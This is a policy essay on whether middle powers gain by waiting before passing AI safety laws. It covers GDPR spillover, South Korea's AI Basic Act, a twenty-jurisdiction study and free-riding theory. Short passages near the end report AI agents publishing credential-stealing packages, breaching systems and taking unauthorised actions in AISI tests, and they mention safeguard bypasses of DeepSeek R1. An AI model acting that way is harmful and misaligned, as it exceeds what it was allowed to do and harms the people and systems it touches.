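The EU sites had averaged 1.57 in April, so the scoring does capture the law's effect. Of the 150 American sites, 58 treated Europeans better than Americans. Only ten promised Americans more than half of the nine items.

That last figure slightly overstates the case, because many of the 150 sites may have had few European users and no need to comply. A fairer comparison is limited to the 52 sites that promised Europeans more than half of the items, since the companies behind them had clearly done the legal work for Europe. Only ten of those sites, or 19%, promised Americans as much.

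Companies may treat people better or worse than they promise in their privacy policies. The study also lacked a comparison group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected, so Frankenreiter had to infer the cause from the timing and content of the changes. Neither problem easily explains why a company would promise Europeans more than Americans on the same page.

Frankenreiter concludes in ProMarket that Google and Facebook were outliers. Facebook changed its policy during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when it needed to reassure its users. Dating services and pornography sites were also more likely than others to extend the protections, presumably because their customers care a lot about privacy. These companies seem to have been responding to demand rather than avoiding the cost of running two policies. The result suggests that privacy rights don't meet Bradford's non-divisibility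 condition, because a company can restrict them to one country by adding a sentence to its policy. It is much weaker evidence about safety work that a developer does while training a model.

### Laws on paper

If companies don't extend the protection to a country themselves, it needs its own law and someone to enforce it. In *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws*, Sonnenberg scored the privacy laws of several countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, Ghana, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Ghana's and Brazil's laws were closest to the GDPR but scored lowest for enforcement intensity. Sonnenberg suggests that embedding a foreign system in national law makes it harder to enforce.

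Sonnenberg's scores measure only the written law, including the enforcement it provides for, not what regulators do. China scored highest for both regulation and enforcement, but he considers its actual protection the weakest because the state has so many exceptions. *Same text, different meaning* adds that Chinese law defines risk largely in terms of economic loss, threats from third parties and the number of people affected, so similar wording leads to different enforcement priorities.

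Brazil's low score is hard to reconcile with the Commission's approval of the country in January 2026, because the Commission is supposed to consider enforcement as well as the law's text. Brazil's regulator may have become more effective since Sonnenberg's assessment, or the Commission may have given more weight to the law's design. The Commission can check how well the law is enforced in its reviews every four years.

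Other governments passed a law but delayed implementing it. India enacted its law in 2023 but did not issue the rules that bring it into force until late 2025. Indonesia passed one in 2022 and set up an agency to enforce it years later, according to IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. A count of countries with data protection laws would have included both during these delays.

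Switzerland brought its data protection law into line with the GDPR in 2023. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy policies, notes that little empirical evidence exists on the effects of such "legal transplants". A country that waited to see whether copying laws works would therefore have had few results to consult.

### What late adopters gained and lost

Few governments that legislated late said they were waiting for Europe, so most did not defer in the strict sense. Their experience still shows what a country can gain by copying a finished text. Brazil passed its data protection law in August 2018, 23 years after the EU's first directive. Its drafters could work from the full text of the GDPR, and companies had already prepared for similar rules in Europe. The law's similarity to the GDPR also helped Brazil complete the EU's adequacy procedure in under five months. South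 Korea, which had legislated earlier, completed the procedure only after two failed negotiations and a major amendment to its law.

In the meantime, only scattered provisions in consumer and internet law protected Brazilians' data. Frankenreiter's results suggest they couldn't have relied on foreign websites to provide the rest of the protection.

Albania, by contrast, passed its first data protection law in March 2008 and replaced it in December 2024 with one that explicitly follows the GDPR, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Albanians therefore had a law, though an imperfect one, for more than 16 years. The government had to rewrite the law once but avoided up to 16 years of harm from having no law. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how well Albania enforced the old law.

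Even if Albania had waited, it would still have had to revise its law later, because the European model keeps changing. The Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR, and *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data* (Decarolis, 2026) describes an EU trying to simplify its rules. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* concludes that revisions to existing laws now matter more than new ones. If every country has to revise its law every decade or so, starting early creates less extra work than it first appears.

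Late adopters also faced a harder test. The European Commission approved Canada's commercial privacy law in 2001, before the Snowden disclosures, and upheld that approval when it reviewed its older decisions in January 2024. Japan and South Korea, which sought approval later, had to negotiate over their intelligence services.

Critics think many countries should not have copied the European model at all. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that EU-style rules impose high compliance costs and restrict the use of data in ways that hold back poorer countries. A country that legislates later can take such evidence into account, including the fall in venture deals after the GDPR. But the more it adapts the European text to its own needs, the less likely it is to get EU approval as quickly as Brazil did.

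### Nothing comparable for AI

No larger jurisdiction offers anything like adequacy to countries that pass an equivalent AI safety law, and no government appears to have proposed doing so in 2025 or 2026. The EU's AI Act does let the EU authorize another country's testing bodies, by agreement, to certify high-risk systems for the European market, which would save some companies a second inspection. But such an agreement would not cover the duties on frontier models, and the other country would not need an AI law like Europe's to qualify.

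The EU could not easily add an adequacy scheme for AI, because the AI Act has no equivalent restriction to lift. Under the GDPR, data can't freely leave Europe unless the destination is safe, so the destination's law matters. The AI Act's duties depend only on selling in Europe, so a British company would face the same European rules even if Britain passed an identical Act. The Commission could agree to accept British test results, but most of the savings would go to American developers.

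A more tempting reward for a middle power would be secure access to frontier models or the chips that run them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a US export rule that gave 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, almost unrestricted access to advanced chips. Companies in most other countries faced limits that they could ease by meeting security requirements. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule. Access under the rule depended on alliance and on security against theft or diversion to China, and none of the 18 had to pass an AI safety law.

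South Korea spent six years pursuing an EU adequacy decision because its companies could use it as soon as it was granted. In AI, the United States controls the access that middle powers most want, but it has no federal safety law for them to match. They could copy the EU's law, but that would not secure access controlled by the United States.

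## Whether AI laws are converging, weakening or diverging

Middle powers get no reward for copying a larger jurisdiction's AI law, and few have legislated on frontier models. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the European Union and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties in force for developers of general-purpose models by 30 July 2026. Many of the others had written about the same risks in guidance, strategies and bills.

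### The twenty-jurisdiction study

Besides the EU and South Korea, the study covers Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers wanted a spread of regions and chose partly by the languages they could read. They then scored each jurisdiction on economic weight, computing resources, diplomacy and other measures to check that the group covered a wide range. The scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The group is not a random sample, however, and it leaves out Vietnam, which has passed an AI law.

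The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in the original text, looking for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Each relevant section normally became one record, which noted who had to act and whether the text was binding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. Because longer documents can produce more records, a long guideline can score higher than a short statute, so the totals measure how much governments have written, not how strict their rules are.

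| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Documents | 101 |
| Provisions in the four areas | 382 |
| Binding provisions in force | 85, or 22% |
| Where most of the binding ones are | EU 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12, South Korea 8 |
| Jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own | 10 |
| Provisions on testing | 136, of which 6 are binding |
| Provisions on reporting incidents | 27, against 78 confirmed absences |

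Most of the 85 binding provisions have little to do with AI safety legislation. Britain's twelve are all in two statutes, on online safety and on crime, and none binds developers of general-purpose models. Brazil's eighteen come from criminal, electoral and court rules. EU law binds France and Germany directly. Of the other 17 jurisdictions, all outside the EU, only South Korea legally requires developers to assess the risks of their models.

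The study is inconsistent about whether Korean law requires developers to evaluate models. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU does, but its chapter on testing counts an article of the Korean law as such a requirement. CEPA describes outside certification under the Korean law as optional, which fits the abstract better.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Their method may partly explain the similarity in form, since they built their categories largely from the EU's AI Act and international texts close to it, but it less easily explains the difference in force.

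### South Korea's law and its suspended fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers generative AI, "high-impact" uses and the most powerful models. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists high-impact areas such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans.

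The duties on powerful models are the part closest to AI safety legislation. They apply only to a system that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, uses the most advanced AI technology, and threatens broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) in ZDNet Korea. The company behind such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development and operation, set up a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and send the results to the science minister.

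South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's, and crossing it has weaker consequences. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is subject to extra duties unless the developer can show that it poses no systemic risk. In South Korea, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is subject to extra duties only if it also meets the other two conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's.

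When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met all three conditions (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), so the law's most demanding part applied to nobody on its first day. Almost a year of new models has come out since then, and the last condition gives officials broad discretion to revise that judgement.

The law covers foreign developers. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, says that a foreign AI company without a Korean office may have to appoint a representative in the country. The requirement applies if the company's revenue was at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, if its AI services earned at least 10 billion won, or if it has a million daily users in Korea.

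South Korea's penalties are far smaller than the EU's. Jie reports that officials can fine a company up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and only after it ignores an order to correct the problem. For a company at the 1 trillion won threshold, that is 0.003% of revenue, while the EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is at least 3%.

For at least a year, the ministry is generally not investigating anyone or imposing even these fines, except after serious harm such as a death. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused companies' request to suspend the duties as well. The difference between pausing enforcement and suspending the duties may be smaller than it sounds, since IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

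South Korea legislated without waiting, but it may still defer enforcement. Officials told reporters in January that they might extend the grace period, due to end in January 2027, depending on international standards and market conditions. In December 2026 the Korean employers' federation asked for more time, according to *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026). The federation argued that detailed standards were still unsettled, and one developer it quoted feared having to rebuild systems when they changed. Countries that wait hope to avoid this kind of rework. But a grace period also gives companies less reason to prepare. In a survey released in January, only 2% of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing.

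South Korean legislators have meanwhile turned to promoting AI. The amendments that took effect in July ask public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and provide support for people who struggle to use AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

### Japan, Vietnam and Brazil

| Law | What it shares with the EU's Act | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, in force since January 2026 | Stricter duties for riskier uses, and labels on AI-generated content | Bans, compulsory outside inspection, fines tied to turnover |
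| Japan, passed in May 2025 | Broad aims such as transparency | Risk categories, bans and penalties |
| Vietnam, in force since March 2026 | Risk categories, checks on high-risk systems, and labels | Apparently, a separate set of duties for frontier models |
| Brazil, still a bill in July 2026 | Banned and high-risk uses, and duties on developers | A fixed deadline for reporting incidents |

Japan's act mainly promotes AI. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, which have a duty to cooperate but face no fine if they don't. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese provision on general-purpose AI in their four areas. This finding may understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a government guideline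 requires suppliers of generative AI to test it before release and again after major updates. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a country's statutes alone may not show what companies are expected to do in practice.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025. The law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and gives companies with existing systems at least a year to comply. Vietnam has no large AI developer to protect and strongly wants foreign investment, so by the competition argument it should have been among the last to legislate. It is too early to know how strictly officials will enforce the law.

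Brazil's Senate approved its AI bill in December 2024, after industry pressure weakened some of the rules on high-risk uses, according to CEPA. The bill was still in committee at the end of July 2026. In Chile, a government bill modelled closely on the EU's AI Act has been before the legislature since 2024, but the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted demanding duties for developers but have not passed them. In this study, almost all the mandatory language on risk assessment outside the EU and South Korea comes from bills.

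### How far the EU's rules have spread

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* tentatively predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread through both companies and foreign laws. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to apply the rules on high-risk systems worldwide. Nobody can check the prediction about high-risk systems yet, because the EU has postponed those rules. The EU now enforces duties on general-purpose models, which were not in the European Commission's original proposal.

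The prediction that other countries would copy the EU's AI Act has done poorly so far. CEPA found few imitators. It singles out Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's approach, and lists Canada and Brazil as drafting similar ones, though Canada's bill had already lapsed. In Peru, Schwab and colleagues found a prohibition in criminal law and nothing in the other three areas they examined. Switzerland decided against copying the Act. Norway is adopting it, but a treaty already commits Norway to much of EU market law, so its adoption is weak evidence about other countries.

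CEPA's explanations are that the Act is hard to copy because it combines product inspections, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes, that the EU moved before international bodies had agreed on an approach, and that its rules impose heavy costs before a product goes on sale. These explanations apply mainly to the Act's rules on high-risk uses, yet foreign drafters have borrowed most from those rules. Schwab and colleagues found governments outside South Korea taking up the high-risk category, whose rules the EU has postponed. No government in the sample had adopted by name the EU's category of general-purpose models, whose rules the EU is enforcing.

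Company documents seem to give stronger evidence of a Brussels effect. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari reports 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation research on 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cite the EU AI Act when describing how they govern AI, 47% are headquartered outside the EU.

Only 13% of the companies in the research (about 386) had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those (about 205) cited the Act. Non-EU companies made up 47% of those citing the Act, or about 96, which is roughly 3% of all the companies studied. Around 34 of the 96 (35%) were American.

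Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also says that it covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. A California company that sells in the EU therefore has to comply, and citing the Act in a corporate report doesn't show that the company applies its rules to customers elsewhere. A test like Frankenreiter's for privacy policies would compare the safeguards and test results behind a model in Europe with those behind the version sold in a country such as Australia.

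Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that copying the EU AI Act can spread the form of EU law without its protections. The EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights but broad powers over its single market, so it wrote the Act as a product safety law. Product safety law treats a risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that might crush a hand, but it works badly for discrimination or surveillance, where many small intrusions can add up to a serious loss of freedom. Companies that meet the technical standards may also assume they have done enough.

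Almada and Radu think this is more likely to happen because companies comply with EU law than because other countries copy it, since most countries don't share the EU's legal limits and can protect rights directly. Their objection also applies less to AI safety legislation. A cyberattack or a biological weapon causes the kind of physical harm that product safety law was designed to prevent, though its probability is much harder to estimate than that of a hand injury from a machine. For frontier models, the more common problem is that governments adopt the EU's terms without its enforcement.

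South Korea's law fits a different account of how rules spread. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) expects governments facing an uncertain technology to watch each other and borrow selectively, and the EU to learn from others as well as teach them. South Korea took its risk-based approach from Europe, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's later law.

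### Testing for a race to the bottom

Repealing a safety law weakens a country's rules, but not passing one leaves them unchanged, even if the government held back for fear of losing investment.

| What governments did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repealed a binding duty | In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which made developers report very large training runs |
| Weakened or postponed duties they had enacted | The EU, for high-risk uses; South Korea, by suspending fines |
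| Dropped a plan or let a bill lapse | Britain and Canada; Australia, until it reversed course in November 2026 |
| Left a bill pending | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Brought new duties into force | The EU for general-purpose models, South Korea, Vietnam and California, with New York to follow in 2027 |

The clearest repeal came from the United States, a larger jurisdiction. No middle power appears to have repealed an AI safety law, but hardly any had one. The EU weakened its Act slightly, even for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on every developer, so the most detailed rules apply only to companies that sign the code.

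The order of events gives some support to the idea of a race. After Trump revoked Biden's order, Britain postponed its bill, Canada's new government turned towards growth, and the EU delayed its high-risk rules. But a race should push rivals in the same direction, and in December 2025 they moved in different directions. Australia dropped its guardrails on the 2nd, Vietnam passed its law on the 10th, and New York's governor signed the state's frontier law later that month. On the 24th, Yoo reported that South Korea had refused to suspend its duties. South Korea has its own AI industry to protect, so if all these countries were responding to the same competitive pressure, it had at least as much reason as Australia to give way.

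Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments have accepted the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He says this belief assumes that moving faster produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the safety given up. He rejects all three assumptions, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies, and that unregulated models could help enemies spread propaganda or build biological weapons.

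Abiri's strongest argument is the one about security, since a government that weakens safeguards to protect itself from a rival may also be arming that rival. His other two arguments are weaker. A gap in test scores that shrinks over one year doesn't prove that leads never last, and scores tend to converge as models approach the maximum. A small lead could also grow if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. The studies of venture capital after the GDPR found American investors pulling back from European companies, which counts against his claim that investment flows towards regulated markets.

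Abiri's title also suggests a trap that his argument doesn't describe. In such a trap, each country gains by cutting its rules whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off. If Abiri is right that deregulation brings no lasting lead, little extra speed and less security, a country loses by deregulating even when its rivals keep their rules. It could then stop without an international agreement, so showing governments evidence of their mistake would matter more than negotiating a treaty.

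Abiri's argument doesn't address the main reasons middle powers defer legislation. His evidence comes mostly from the United States and China, which are competing to lead. Few people in Ottawa or Canberra expect their country to build the world's best model. Their ministers worry about losing a data centre, access to someone else's model or a trade deal, and they would still have those worries even if all three assumptions were false.

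### A slow start that looks like divergence

The study is a single snapshot, but scoring each jurisdiction 1 if it has binding duties in force on frontier model developers, and 0 if it doesn't, allows a rough comparison over time. Counting France and Germany as part of the EU leaves 18 jurisdictions. Before August 2025 they all scored 0. By July 2026 two scored 1, which raised the average from 0 to 0.11 and the standard deviation from 0 to 0.31.

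A rising average score with a growing spread is divergence, and it rules out a race to the bottom in enacted law on frontier models, at least among these jurisdictions. But the first years of convergence would look the same, because the spread on a score like this grows until half the group has legislated and then shrinks. Britain, Canada and Australia also dropped plans, probably in part because of competition or American pressure, and the score does not include those plans.

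The evidence is also very thin. Even if the 17 jurisdictions outside the EU were a random sample, one adopter among them would be consistent with a true adoption rate anywhere from under 1% to about 29%. Governments watch each other, so the 17 decisions are not independent. Two or three new laws could quickly change the result. By December 2026, the EU's duties on general-purpose models had been in force for only 16 months, whereas South Korea's version of the EU's chemicals law took seven and a half years.

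For now, laws on frontier models are better described as diverging than as converging or weakening. This divergence doesn't explain why most countries have no such laws. Some may be waiting for a template, and others may have noticed that developers already test their models to satisfy the EU and California, which protects users elsewhere at no cost to their own governments.

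## Free-riding on other countries' safeguards

A frontier model that refuses a dangerous request in Paris or San Francisco usually refuses it in Toronto and Sydney too. If this free protection is good enough, a government has a reason to leave AI safety legislation to others even when no investment or trade deal is at stake.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and people who don't pay can't be excluded. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI. A lower risk of worldwide catastrophe is a public good, but much of what produces that safety is not, because skilled testers are scarce and companies can keep their methods secret.

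Safeguards inside a model differ in which countries they protect. One that stops the model from giving its users dangerous medical advice helps only countries where the model is on sale, and the Mythos order showed how quickly a government can cut off foreigners' access. But a safeguard that prevents an American user from designing a virus protects everybody, including people who have never had access to the model.

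### Five countries and one safeguard

Suppose five equal countries would each gain 1 from a safeguard, and whichever country makes it pays 3. The total gain of 5 exceeds the cost, but no country will pay 3 alone to gain 1. If all five split the cost, each would pay 0.6 and come out 0.4 ahead. But a country would do better by staying out and letting the other four pay 0.75 each. It would gain the full 1, while the others would still come out 0.25 ahead. If every government reasons this way, nobody makes the safeguard.

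If one country grows until the safeguard is worth 4 to it, it gains 1 even after paying the full cost of 3. It therefore acts, and the other four countries gain 1 each without paying. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could do the same for AI safety by setting standards for their own reasons. They add that great powers acting separately may also race each other, which would undo some of the benefit.

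Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used similar reasoning to explain why the small members of NATO spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did. They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence, and Little Atlantis would buy 4. As allies, each benefits from what the other buys, so together they would have 14, more than either would choose to buy. Big Atlantis cuts back until the total is 10. Little Atlantis wanted only 4 and already has 10, so it buys nothing. The total is also too low for the alliance as a whole, because Big Atlantis ignores what an eleventh unit would be worth to its ally. When the model accounts for each country's income, the small ally may pay something, but still less than its share.

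Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on NATO's figures for 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of the 14 members' economies and their defence shares was 0.49, where 1 would mean that a larger economy always spent a larger share. Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa, spent 7.7% despite having the second-smallest economy. Without Portugal, the correlation is 0.73.

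Later evidence gives less support to the idea that small countries free-ride. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* summarises a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, which found little sign that members with a small share of the alliance's GDP free-ride. One likely reason is that an army also serves the country that pays for it, as Portugal's did. AI safety legislation also has both shared and national benefits. A duty to test models protects people everywhere, while a duty to tell the Australian government about incidents in Australia mainly protects Australians.

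Even if the model is right, a small country can have reason to act. Little Atlantis stops paying for defence because it already has more than it would have bought for itself, but a government that wants more protection than EU and Californian law provides still has a reason to add some. A country also counts as "larger" in the model if it places a higher value on the good, so a small country that is badly exposed to AI-enabled crime may have more reason to act than a big one that isn't.

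Olson and Zeckhauser make an exception for all-out war, when governments stop treating their allies' strength as a chance to save money. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 as American forces joined in. A government that regarded AI as an emergency on that scale would probably keep working on its own safeguards even after California passed a law.

### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

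In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of countries' contributions. Suppose three countries put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9. If the efforts add, the world gets 16, which falls to 14 if the least active country stops contributing. If only the largest effort counts, the world gets 9 whether or not that country contributes. If the smallest effort sets the level, the world gets 2, which falls to 0 if that country stops.

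Hirshleifer expected free-riding to be worst when only the best effort counts, because one contributor is enough, and mildest when the weakest effort counts, because a country that does too little also hurts itself. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong experimental support for this prediction.

The benefit of model testing depends mostly on the best team's work. Once a capable team finds a way round a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it, a second team that finds the same trick adds nothing. AI Impacts (2016) said technical safety work follows this pattern, as does defence against asteroids. Extra teams do help if they look for different things. For example, a Korean team may notice that a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Korean.

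**Incident reporting** depends on the sum of countries' efforts. One report of an AI agent breaking into a computer system could be a fluke, but ten from different countries would show a pattern if someone combined them. Schwab and colleagues found no law or guideline in the twenty jurisdictions they studied that requires anyone to combine reports across developers, so even the countries that require reports currently produce less of this public good than they could.

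**The security of model weights** depends on the least secure place that holds a copy, since a thief needs only one. A middle power that hosts no frontier models can therefore neglect weight security without harming anyone. If it attracts data centres that run those models, its security standards start to matter to the whole world. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, securing copies of them no longer serves a purpose.

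**Limits on training** are a form of "mutual restraint", another class of public good that AI Impacts takes from the economist Scott Barrett. Countries supply this kind of good by not doing something, and his examples include the ban on nuclear tests. Like weight security, restraint fails if one capable country does not take part, and the temptation to stay out is strong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that countries gain when others restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own advantages. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the means to halt dangerous development everywhere, through international agreement.

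The countries with the most to give up would make most of the sacrifice. Zeckhauser later noted that when the oil cartel OPEC needed to cut production, its biggest producer, Saudi Arabia, had to make disproportionately deep cuts. The United States and China would be in Saudi Arabia's position. Most middle powers would give up little by agreeing not to host training runs, since nobody had planned to hold any there, but one with cheap electricity and plenty of chips could undermine the agreement.

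A country can therefore leave some of this work to others without making the world much less safe. If Canada never tests a frontier model, British, American and European testers may well find the same flaws. But other countries can't make up for Canada hosting the model's weights in a badly guarded building.

### What comes free and what doesn't

| Protection | Can a country without its own law have it? | Reason |
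|---|---|---|
| Safety training inside a model | Usually | Developers can sell the same trained model in every market |
| Repairs after foreign testers find a flaw | Usually | The developer updates the model for everyone |
| Published safety reports | Yes | Anyone can read them |
| Notice of incidents on its own soil | Not by right | Developers owe their reports to other governments |
| Evidence that a developer hasn't published | Not by right | Only a regulator with legal powers can demand it |
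| Liability in its own courts | Only under its general law | A foreign statute doesn't normally create a claim at home |
| Rules for its own hospitals, police and employers | No | Foreign law governs use there only in special cases |

Middle powers now get more protection from other countries' safeguards without passing their own laws. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an American executive order signed in June asks developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, but if the agencies persuade a developer to fix a problem, foreign customers benefit too.

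Switzerland is the best-documented case of a country relying on another jurisdiction's law. Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant Swiss document on general-purpose AI, and the expert who reviewed their Swiss findings attributed this to the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. On this one expert's account, Switzerland chose to free-ride. That choice has limits, because the Act gives Swiss regulators no power over a model that an American company sells in Zurich.

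The protection also depends on which models people use. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that Chinese models with freely available weights have weaker safeguards and are harder for Western regulators to reach. It cites tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which easily bypassed the safeguards of one such model, DeepSeek's R1. A country whose companies switch to cheaper Chinese models will lose much of the protection it had been getting from the EU and California. A foreign election could also end that protection, as happened with the reporting duties in President Biden's order.

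The most serious gap is in notice of incidents. Under the EU AI Act, developers report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which may share the information with its American counterparts, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. California can pass the reports it receives to the federal government and some state agencies. Ministers in Canada or Australia have no right to see either set of reports. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

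Foreign regulators don't hear about every incident either. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear what counts as a "serious incident".

Schwab and colleagues found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, do not require anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Canada already has a body that evaluates models and could receive such reports.

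Published safety reports leave a similar gap in evidence. A British official can read what a developer chose to say about its tests, but can't require the full results or an explanation of what was left out. That information could also matter in court. Someone in Leeds harmed by a model can already sue for negligence, but has to persuade a judge that the developer should have done more. A British statute could specify what developers must do and require them to keep the records that would prove a breach.

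### Leicht's case against laws aimed at developers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence how developers build frontier models. He wrote in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) that this approach "was always a long shot; today it's actively harmful". He was addressing AI safety campaigners and their funders more than ministers, but his argument is the most developed defence of not legislating.

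He doubts that such laws would survive a real conflict. If an EU requirement became expensive, a developer could escape it by asking the American government for help and using its own economic weight. In his view, rules of this kind spread most easily when mid-level officials write them and few politicians are watching, as happened with the GDPR, but that is no longer possible with AI. He also questions whether the EU's code of practice adds enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort that campaigners put into it.

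The harm Leicht describes is political. Opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and public talk of constraining America from abroad makes treaties harder to get. Campaigners also lose influence in their own countries when they ask a government to use its limited leverage over Washington for the whole world's benefit. This is the free-rider problem as faced by a country that would contribute. In the five-country example, Leicht would be advising a small country not to give up 3 to gain 1.

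He wants campaigners to work on defences against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, the economic damage to countries whose income flows to American laboratories, and avoiding wars that advanced AI might set off. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Events since January have partly tested Leicht's argument about enforcement. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face, although the company could have argued that the EU duty did not apply. The Commission reads that duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, whereas most of SB 53's reporting categories require death, injury or very large damage. The European rules therefore add to California's for incidents of this kind. But the Commission hasn't yet forced a developer to do anything expensive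 against Washington's wishes, which is the case Leicht has in mind.

The claim of political harm is harder to check. Members of Congress have proposed strict frontier laws, so the European label hasn't kept them from taking up the subject, though it may have reduced support for their bills. The White House's objection to British testing in September is consistent with Leicht's description of an administration that closely guards its companies, but no British law had prompted it.

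Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have already made the change Leicht recommends, because most of their provisions concern the local use of AI rather than its development. Leicht could answer that governments had more sense than the campaigners, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that laws aimed at developers have taken up little of these governments' effort so far. It also shows that focusing on local use doesn't meet every local need, since eight of the twenty countries still don't require incident reporting.

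Leicht's critique fits some kinds of AI safety legislation much better than others. He accepts that a national law formally sets only the conditions for entering a market, but says it regulates development in practice if a company has to change how it develops its models to meet them. That is a fair objection to a law that requires models to pass a state test before release. But requiring companies to tell the British government within days if a model breaks into a British hospital's computers would change almost nothing about development. This requirement would serve the narrow national interest that Leicht wants campaigners to respect, and no foreign law imposes it.

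Others think Leicht gives up too much influence over the models themselves. Forethought, a research group, published a plan for middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can and use it to ensure that a future superintelligence would refuse to help the United States or China overpower them. Leicht does not rule out something like this if middle powers become stronger first. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview recorded in June 2026, he expects that, by default, countries without frontier models will take on all the risk and get few of the benefits. According to the page introducing the interview, he wants middle powers to build such models together. If they did, they would have their own developers to regulate.

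### Contributions other than laws

A country can also contribute to AI safety without passing a law. *Middle powers in AI governance* suggests that middle powers should fund work that no single government or company is doing, such as collecting incident data, auditing AI systems and monitoring laboratories from outside.

In July 2026, Britain's AISI reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. It recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. British taxpayers funded the work, but any government or developer can use the findings. The benefit from testing depends mainly on the best single effort, so one good institute in a mid-sized country can be worth more to the world than a dozen weak testing laws. Blomquist and colleagues see a role for "safety entrepreneurs", countries with advanced AI that stay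 out of great-power rivalry and can therefore share safety work more freely.

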